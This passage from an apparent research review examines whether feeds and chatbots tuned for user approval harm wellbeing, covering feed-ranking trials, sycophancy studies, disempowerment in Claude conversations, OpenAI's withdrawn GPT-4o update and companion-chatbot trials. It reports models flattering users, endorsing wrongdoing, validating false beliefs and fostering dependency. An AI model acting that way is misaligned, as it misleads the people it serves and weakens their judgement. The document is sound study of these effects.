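Studies without random assignment can look more alarming. Stray and colleagues mention one that repeatedly asked Twitter users how they were feeling and found that using the platform was associated with lower wellbeing shortly afterwards. But people may feel worse because of the boredom or bad news that led them to Twitter, and only an experiment can reliably separate that explanation from an effect of the platform itself.

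### Newer feed experiments

In more recent field experiments, researchers have changed the ranking instead of turning it off. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts lower in people's feeds on X. Stray and colleagues report that after ten days, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and about the other had shrunk by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

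Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer version on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. Across all five, the same gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 points, and an index of political hostility fell by 0.027 SD. These effects are very small, though the gap in the United States has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year.

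Wellbeing did not detectably change. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. A less divisive feed can therefore sometimes increase use, so users' behaviour doesn't always conflict with the interests of society.

But people with the alternative feeds reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on average. The effect was larger for the feed that added news and for the one that showed politicians and others taking positions unexpected for their side. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike having their preconceptions challenged. Their rankings may also have displaced posts that users valued. If so, the alternative feeds slightly improved how people regarded their political opponents but made their experience of the platforms slightly worse, with no measured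 change in how their lives went.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, but people mostly browse social media on phones, where the usual ranking remained in place. The final survey also drew only 3,739 responses, although people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The result is good evidence that modest changes to the ranking on a computer have little effect on wellbeing, but weaker evidence about a thorough redesign, which might also change what people post.

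### What happens when people stop using a platform?

The best-known evidence of a gap between behaviour and wellbeing is several years old. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They became less politically polarised, and their subjective wellbeing rose.

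They had been using Facebook by choice, yet on average they reported being better off without it, which is evidence that Facebook harmed them compared with not having it. After the four weeks they used Facebook much less than before and put a lower money value on having it. They may have found that they missed it less than they had expected, or the habit may have weakened. Economists often measure the benefit of a free service by asking how much money people would want to give it up. Allcott and colleagues conclude that such figures may overstate what Facebook was worth to its users.

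Those who left Facebook also knew less about the news. A hedonist can ignore this unless it affects how the participants feel. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good has to weigh it against the extra time with friends. The participants also knew they had left, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

A more basic limit is that people who leave Facebook lose the ranking, the advertisements, the groups and the messages from old friends all at once. Their wellbeing might have improved mainly because they had more free time, which they could also have gained by spending less time on an unranked feed. The experiment on X tests ranking better because it kept people on the platform, and it found no significant effect on wellbeing.

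### How much use do people wish they could avoid?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that tested whether people use social media more than they would like. Around 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 took part, and the study focused on six major platforms. It had two interventions, each designed to detect a different part of what the economists call addiction.

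In the first, people received money for a limited period if they reduced their social media use. They continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. In the second, people could set limits on their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially. Someone who expects to use her phone exactly as much as she wants has no reason to set limits, so this suggests that people had problems with self-control.

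Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people make plans and fail to follow them, so it is less certain than the finding that people reduce their use when they can set limits.

The experiment supports the assumption in the earlier model of session length and utility that people keep watching after they have had enough. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that people paid little attention to how habits form and were partly unaware of their own self-control problems, which suggests that they may not stay away from an app that harms them.

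This is mainly a gap between behaviour and reflective preference, because someone who sets a limit is expressing a wish about what they will want later. There is also some evidence about people's lives. In *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a report from the Stanford institute SIEPR, participants said they had become less likely to lose sleep over their phones or to use them to procrastinate or distract themselves from anxiety. But a limit can also fail to help someone, for example if they set it out of guilt and then miss a conversation they would have enjoyed.

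*Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the three economists, still attributes about a third of use to addiction. It relies on the same experiment from 2020, so it isn't a second measurement. The data come from an unusual year, when the pandemic kept many people at home. They also don't show how much of the addiction was due to ranking, since messages from friends can be habit-forming too.

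### Users who would prefer that nobody used the platform

People can also be worse off without having any trouble with self-control. Suppose, as an invented example, that a month in which a student and her classmates all use TikTok is worth $40 more to her than a month in which she alone goes without it. A month in which nobody uses it is worth $60 more to her than going without it alone. She would have to be paid at least $40 to give up the app by herself, so the standard measure counts TikTok as a benefit to her of $40 a month. Yet she would be $20 better off if it didn't exist. Using the app is her best choice as long as the others use it, and every one of her classmates may be in the same position.

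Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern in experiments that asked college students about TikTok and Instagram, with real incentives to answer carefully. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms benefited the students. Once the researchers included the harm a platform does to people who don't use it, the overall effect was negative. A 2023 version of the paper reports that large shares of active users would prefer that each platform did not exist.

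Whether the platform helps or harms the student in the example depends on the comparison. She is better off staying than leaving by herself, but she would be better off still if nobody had it. Neither her clicks nor an A/B test of a new feed would reveal this, because both are measured while her classmates still use the platform. An experiment that pays individuals to leave could also miss some of the harm. If leaving alone means missing out on friends' plans, the people who left Facebook in 2018 may have gained less than they would have if everyone had left.

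Bursztyn and colleagues measured the harm in money, by the students' own valuation. They did not remove the platforms from whole campuses and track the students' moods or friendships. Students may be wrong about how they would spend the time, just as Facebook users seem to have misjudged how much they would lose by giving it up. College students also care a lot about what their friends are doing, so a retired person who uses Instagram mainly to see pictures of her grandchildren might answer very differently. The trap would also exist with a chronological feed, as long as being left out was unpleasant enough.

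### Which gap does each study show?

| Study and date of data | Compared with | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter audit, 2023 | Chronological feed | Behaviour and stated preference, for political tweets |
| X experiment, 2023 | Chronological feed | Engagement rose when people switched to the ranked feed, but wellbeing did not |
| Alternative rankings, 2024–25 | The platforms' usual ranking | Small changes in use and experience, none detected in wellbeing |
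| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | No Facebook for the participant | Behaviour and wellbeing |
| Digital addiction, 2020 | Less use, with payments or self-set limits | Behaviour and reflective preference |
| TikTok and Instagram, published 2025 | No platform for anyone | Individual behaviour and preferences about everyone's use |

The first three studies isolate the effect of ranking, and none of them found that it lowered wellbeing. The Twitter audit measured only momentary feelings, and the other two found no significant effect on wellbeing. The remaining three studies provide evidence of larger losses, but from social media as a whole. There is good evidence that engagement ranking selects political posts that people would rather not see, at least for Twitter in early 2023. Showing that it makes their lives worse would require an experiment that changes the ranking on people's phones, lasts for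 months, and is large enough to detect a loss of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

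## Do people rate flattering and disempowering chatbots higher?

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people wrote for many readers, a chatbot writes each answer for the person who will rate it. That person has often made clear which answer they hope for. If people reward agreement even when they are in the wrong, training on their ratings will make chatbots flatter them. The simulated users described earlier rewarded harmful answers because researchers designed them to, but there is now evidence about real people too.

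### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Older tests of sycophancy check whether a model agrees with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it flatters them while disagreeing with what they said.

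The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts whose authors had lost the vote. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They then calculated

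endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that do not)

and counted only replies that explicitly took a side.

| Prompts | People's endorsement rate | Models' average endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors lost the vote | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
| Potentially harmful actions | none given | 47% |

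Cheng and colleagues describe the gap between models and people on advice as 48%, meaning percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the paper's chart, where the models range from 38 to 55 points above the human rate. An average gap of 48 points means that the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did, not 48% more often.

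That comparison is the strongest of the three because people and models answered the same questions. But most replies to the advice questions took no explicit side, and the median model's rate is based on only 885 replies that did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports that models still endorsed users much more than people did when the researchers tried other ways of counting the replies that took no side.

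The Reddit result is harder to interpret. On average, the models sided with the post's author in 51% of cases, but the researchers told them to output only a verdict, so a model guessing at random would have sided with the author about half the time. The differences between models are more informative. According to The Decoder, Gemini sided with the author in 18% of cases and Qwen in 79%, so language models don't inevitably do so at a high rate.

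### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their analysis plans in advance. All the participants lived in the United States.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Forum readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read either GPT-4o's answer or a version rewritten to tell them they were in the wrong. The researchers also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like. In the second experiment, 801 people read the machine-like answers, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the text.

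The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Its 800 participants each recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding somebody, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a hidden instruction to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeing answer compared with a critical one, in points on scales that run up to 7.

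| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
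| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The measure of willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, willingness to repair fell by about 10%, while the feeling of being in the right rose by about 25% and the stated likelihood of returning rose by 13%.

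One can use the published confidence intervals to compare the live-chat effects with the ordinary variation between people. The average person who talked to the agreeing chatbot felt more in the right than about 74% of those who talked to the critical one, and gave a higher quality rating than about 63% of them. Willingness to repair changed less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It probably averaged about 4.4 after the agreeing chat and 4.9 after the critical one, so the flattered participants were still slightly inclined, on average, to make amends.

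If a company had run the live chat as an A/B test and looked only at ratings, trust and intention to return, it would have released the agreeing chatbot. It would have noticed the loss only if it had also asked about the conflict.

The messages participants wrote to the other person followed the same pattern. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. An exploratory analysis suggests this was partly because the agreeing answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The answer the brother chose also left out his sister's point of view. It included a draft message to her but no question about her week.

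Participants trusted an answer more if they thought a person had written it, but labelling it as AI-written did not significantly change how far agreement shifted their judgement of the conflict. A machine-like tone did not protect them from this effect either. Participants often called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair", and Cheng and colleagues found in the preprint that these descriptions were about as common after agreement as after criticism.

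### Is agreement always unjustified?

In the first two experiments, Reddit readers' verdicts gave the researchers some reason to call the agreement unjustified. The third experiment had no such check. Some participants were probably in the right in their own conflicts, but the critical chatbot had instructions to condemn them anyway. Suppose a woman stopped inviting a cousin who had repeatedly insulted her guests. A chatbot that persuaded her to apologise would make her more willing to repair the relationship, but it might not help her or improve her judgement.

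The critical chatbot is also an unusual comparison, because most people would dislike hearing that their conduct was morally unacceptable. The gap in ratings may therefore exaggerate how much approval a tactful chatbot would lose by being candid. The experiments didn't test an answer like the rejected one in the quarrel between the brother and sister, which sympathised first and then asked a question. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

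Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery could leave people worse off than if they had not asked for advice, but their design also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether flattery harmed people or only failed to help them.

Participants gave all their answers immediately after one reading or one conversation. Nobody knows whether they later apologised, whether the other person would have welcomed an apology, or whether either of them was happier a month later. Feeling in the right and intending to apologise are not measures of wellbeing. The experiments are good evidence that agreement changes people's judgements and intentions, but weaker evidence about how it affects their lives.

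The imagined dilemmas show that people rate undeserved agreement above deserved criticism, but not how they rate agreement they deserve. We would need to know both to judge ratings as evidence.

### What counts as disempowerment?

Sharma and colleagues, whose study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude included the users who regretted sending its drafts, wanted to know how often a chatbot might undermine people's own judgement. They say that a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that

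1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not true to her own values;
3. her actions don't fit her values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature, even though she values nature more. Or it could write a public comment for her that does not express her position. In each case, she might later regret what she did.

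The definition concerns what happens in a particular situation, not whether people lose skills, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS is not disempowered. Asking for advice isn't disempowering in itself either. A patient who relies on a doctor gives up some control, and whether this is bad for her depends on what the doctor does with it.

A transcript seldom shows a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, or signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They used conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

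Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

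Distorted beliefs most often came from sycophantic validation. Claude agreed with some users that they were under surveillance, or labelled a partner a narcissist after hearing only one side. For actions, the most common pattern was that Claude wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner, and the user appeared to send it unchanged. Users usually asked for these judgments and scripts, and few objected to them.

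Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. If the rating model wrongly judged one harmless conversation in 2,000 to be severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the reported rate for distorted beliefs. In validation tests, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so being off by one can mean confusing a moderate case with a severe one. The model probably also misses some cases, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. The difference between topics is more reliable than the exact rates, since errors would have to be much more common in some topics than in others to produce it.

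The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found signs that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of these users reported lost money, legal trouble or damaged relationships. These cases are closer to actual harm than anything in the experiments, but there was no comparison group, so one can't tell how many of these users would have done much the same without Claude.

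### Ratings before and after users act

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each type of disempowerment potential, they compared the thumbs-up rate for conversations with moderate or severe potential to the rate for all rated conversations.

The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings for all three types. The pattern held across topics, so it is not just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

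When the conversation contained signs that the user had acted, the share of thumbs-up fell well below the average for actions and value judgements, probably because many of these users had come to regret what they did. It stayed above the average for distorted beliefs. People who had acted on a false belief mostly still believed it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation lower.

A thumbs-up given before the user sends the message is therefore an immediate rating, while one given afterwards is closer to reflective endorsement, because she has seen some of the results. A developer could learn more from a few later ratings than from many immediate ones. But even later ratings would miss cases where the user never discovers that Claude misled her.

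Users chose whether to give feedback, so the conversations they rated may be ones they found unusually good or bad. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The results show that disempowerment potential was associated with approval, but not that it caused the approval. Users may instead have liked getting a detailed and confident reply.

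### Does a reward model favour these answers?

High ratings for disempowering replies matter most if training makes such replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They created 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation.

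Suppose that half of Claude's answers to a prompt are disempowering, and that N is 4. If the preference model always scored disempowering answers lower than the others, the chosen answer would be disempowering only when all four were, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If it always scored them higher, the probability would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If its scores were unrelated to whether an answer was disempowering, the probability would be 50% for any N.

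The real preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Stronger optimisation did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. This is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, since a reward model that simply copied users' approval should have raised the rate. But optimising for helpful, honest and harmless answers, as this model scores them, would not remove the problem.

The test used one preference model and unrealistic prompts. The model that classified the answers was noisy, and sometimes treated near-identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". The classification is also debatable in principle, because it counted directly answering a request for a moral judgement as disempowering, but not refusing or redirecting the user to her own values. Some people who prefer the direct answer may want an opinion to argue with, so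 their preference is not necessarily a mistake.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. This is the best-known case of a developer training a model on user approval. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update did well in A/B tests. OpenAI's longer account explains why the signal had a large effect.

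The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and that thumbs data scores the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. If thumbs data has a weight of w and the primary signal a weight of 1 − w, the candid answer's lead is

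(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

The candid answer leads by 0.2 points at a weight of 20% and trails by 0.2 at 30%. If another change halves the candid answer's lead on the primary signal to 0.5 points, it trails at 20% too. A developer who tested each change separately could approve both and get a flattering model by combining them.

OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. Its staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers noticed a change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

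OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

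OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but it comes from the company itself. It gives no figures for the A/B tests or for how much more sycophantic the model became. It also doesn't measure what happened to users, so it can't show how many people were worse off for having used the model during those few days. It is still good evidence that a system can score well on user approval while becoming worse by its developer's own standards.

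The episode also shows that users can object to heavy flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", The Decoder reports. Milder flattery may be harder to notice. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, and all of them endorsed users far more often than people did. Withdrawing the update removed the most obvious flattery, but the chatbot may still have agreed with users too readily.

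### Are newer models less sycophantic?

The endorsement rates are for models that Cheng and colleagues tested between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may not hold for current chatbots. Anthropic writes, without giving figures, that sycophancy has declined across generations of models but has not disappeared.

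In the conversations that Claude's users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The rise also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Newer versions of Claude may have contributed, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may complain less about basic mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

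A chatbot can take over someone's decisions without flattering her, so disempowerment potential could rise even as sycophancy falls. For example, a user who asks for the exact words to end a relationship may get a thoughtful, honest draft and still send a message that doesn't express what she thinks. Anthropic therefore considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient for addressing disempowerment.

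The experiments on people should go out of date more slowly than the endorsement rates, because participants in the first two read fixed texts, and in the third the researchers controlled which side the chatbot took. A newer model that agreed as readily would probably affect people similarly, while one that agreed less often would expose fewer people to those effects.

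## What happens over weeks of chatbot use?

The experiments on flattery questioned people right after a conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may come to like it less or miss it more, and any effect on her mood or friendships will take time to appear. Several research groups have therefore followed people for between five days and a month.

### A chatbot that acts like a friend

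Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with its user. At one extreme it was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

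The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. From pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding answers, the researchers trained another list of numbers, v, which they added to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

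The model is more likely to give relationship-seeking answers when λ is positive and relationship-avoiding ones when it is negative. The trial used five values from −1 to 1 with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A written instruction to be friendly might have had a similar effect, but users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner, the steered model's manner barely changed.

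Between April and June 2025, 2,028 UK adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ and a type of topic, either emotional matters such as health and relationships, or debates about UK policy. For half of the participants, the model had notes on their earlier conversations. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

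The table compares people whose model was relationship-seeking with people whose model was relationship-avoiding. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.34 points |
| Separation distress | +6.04 points |
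| Reliance on the model | +2.71 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.83 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People enjoyed the relationship-seeking model more but didn't find it more useful. Its lead in engagingness over the relationship-avoiding model shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Its rating fell by 0.17 points per session while the relationship-avoiding model's rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

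Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how engaging people will later find a relationship-seeking model. But people still rated the model more engaging after a month, so a developer who waited four weeks to collect the same ratings would still have chosen it.

Engagingness and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. The researchers tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model behaved like Llama steered to λ = 0.28, closer to that peak than to the unsteered version. Newer models may behave differently.

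Friendliness and flattery are also hard to separate in this trial. On tests of sycophancy, the steered model's score rose steadily with λ, from about 37% at λ = −1.5 to about 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. People may therefore have enjoyed the model partly because it agreed with them.

### Wanting the chatbot more and liking it less

The trial measured separation distress by asking people each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This sadness grew by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking model. Growing attachment isn't bad in itself. Kirk and colleagues note that excitement also fades in long human relationships while attachment deepens. But good friends usually come to understand each other better over time, whereas people's sense that the model understood them fell by about 1.7 points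 a week.

The researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, to see whether the same people were affected in both ways. Liking was how engaging and likeable a person found the model, and wanting was their separation distress. The researchers borrowed this distinction from Berridge and Robinson, who applied it to addiction.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
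|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23.0% who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. Combined with the published odds ratio, that difference of about 4.3 percentage points implies that the pattern occurred in roughly 25% of people with the relationship-seeking model and 21% with the relationship-avoiding one. Most people who showed it with the relationship-seeking model would therefore probably have shown it with the other model too. Compared with political topics, emotional topics had an effect of the same size. Combining a relationship-seeking model with emotional topics, which is closest to how people use AI companions,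 produced one extra case for every 11 people.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each change, so the 23% includes anyone whose liking fell and sadness rose, even very slightly. Most of the rise in separation distress also came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model. Some may have been sorry that a pleasant, paid routine was ending, without craving the model.

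At the end of the study, a behavioural test let participants either finish immediately or spend extra time, unpaid, saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the others, so the weekly question seems to measure something real. But people with the relationship-seeking model were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with the relationship-avoiding one.

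The wish for future companionship was stronger after a month with the relationship-seeking model, but a single session had no detectable effect on it a month later. Repeated use therefore seems to have created some of the demand. Whether that is good for people depends on how the companionship affects them.

### Did a month of conversation help?

People's emotional and social health ended up about the same whichever manner the chatbot had. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so even a small average difference is unlikely. The relationship-seeking model improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder one, but this advantage also shrank over the month. Its greater appeal was therefore a poor guide to its effect on health, although the comparison shows a lack of benefit rather than harm.

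Discussing emotional matters for a month left people with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than discussing politics did. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the emotional group would score lower than about 52% of the political group.

This could mean that talking about one's problems with a chatbot is bad for people, or that talking about politics is good for them. To decide between these explanations, Kirk and colleagues used the people who had only one session as a baseline. The political group ended the month 0.09 SD above that baseline. The emotional group ended 0.01 SD above it, which is not detectably different. If emotional conversations had made people worse off, their scores should have fallen below the baseline. The researchers therefore suggest that these people missed a chance to spend the same minutes on conversations that did them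 more good, which is a benefit forgone in the terms used for the brother's quarrel.

That reading is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session study or the month-long one. If taking part in a daily study itself lifts emotional health by 0.09 SD, perhaps by providing a routine and some money, then the political conversations had no effect and the emotional ones did harm by cancelling out the lift. The published interval for the political group's 0.09 SD gain also seems to contain an error, because it runs from 0.08 to 0.25 SD and so is far from centred on that figure.

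The comparison also complicates the paper's summary that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to health. If the political group's gain was real and the conversations caused it, some AI use did help, though not the kind people turn to for comfort.

### Following a chatbot's advice

People may gain little from emotional conversations in general but still benefit from acting on advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this with 2,302 UK adults. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how they were doing.

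About 76% of people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. People were no less likely to follow high-stakes advice than low-stakes advice.

Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower on wellbeing than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a scale that combined ten questionnaires. The researchers think chatting about hobbies temporarily improved people's wellbeing. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and average wellbeing in both groups had returned roughly to its starting level.

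Participants who followed the advice had improved more than those who did not. The same was true in the hobby group, where a tip about gardening, for example, was unlikely to have repaired a marriage. A more likely explanation than the advice itself is that people who act on suggestions are already more ready to make changes, or are more inclined to give a researcher good news.

Anderson and colleagues cite this trial in their case against training chatbots on immediate approval, but it doesn't show that such training is to blame, because the researchers varied the topic and the model's instructions, not how developers had trained it. Everyone in the trial also talked to a chatbot, so it shows only that advice brought no more lasting benefit than a casual chat. One conversation may be too little to change a general wellbeing score, and good advice about asking for a different shift at work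 can be worth having even if the score stays the same.

The advice was also safer than it might be elsewhere, because an automatic filter checked each of the chatbot's messages and replaced any that seemed harmful. The researchers later found that, without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

### Human company after a flattering chatbot

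A chatbot could leave someone's general wellbeing unchanged and still alter how she feels about other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 US adults in four groups for three weeks. Participants in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with GPT-4o about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. One group used a sycophantic version that affirmed their views, another used a neutral version that offered several perspectives, and the third used a version that challenged them. The fourth group did not talk to the chatbot.

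People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. But those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This difference of 0.20 SD means that the average person with the sycophantic chatbot was less satisfied than about 58% of those with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with others, but they seem to have enjoyed that time less.

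Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People using the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points. People with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not vary the gap directly.

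In a related experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. For example, someone who had quarrelled with his sister might not call a friend who would have told him to apologise.

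People nevertheless tend to choose the sycophantic version. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The version most people preferred after a short trial was therefore also the one that lowered social satisfaction over three weeks. But these were different participants, and the people who chose the sycophantic chatbot might not have been the ones who lost satisfaction.

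The researchers measured social satisfaction weekly, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the reported loss is relative to a neutral chatbot. The loss could reflect harm, or the neutral chatbot could have helped people appreciate their friends. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the main outcomes, so another trial should check the result. General mood did not differ between the three versions.

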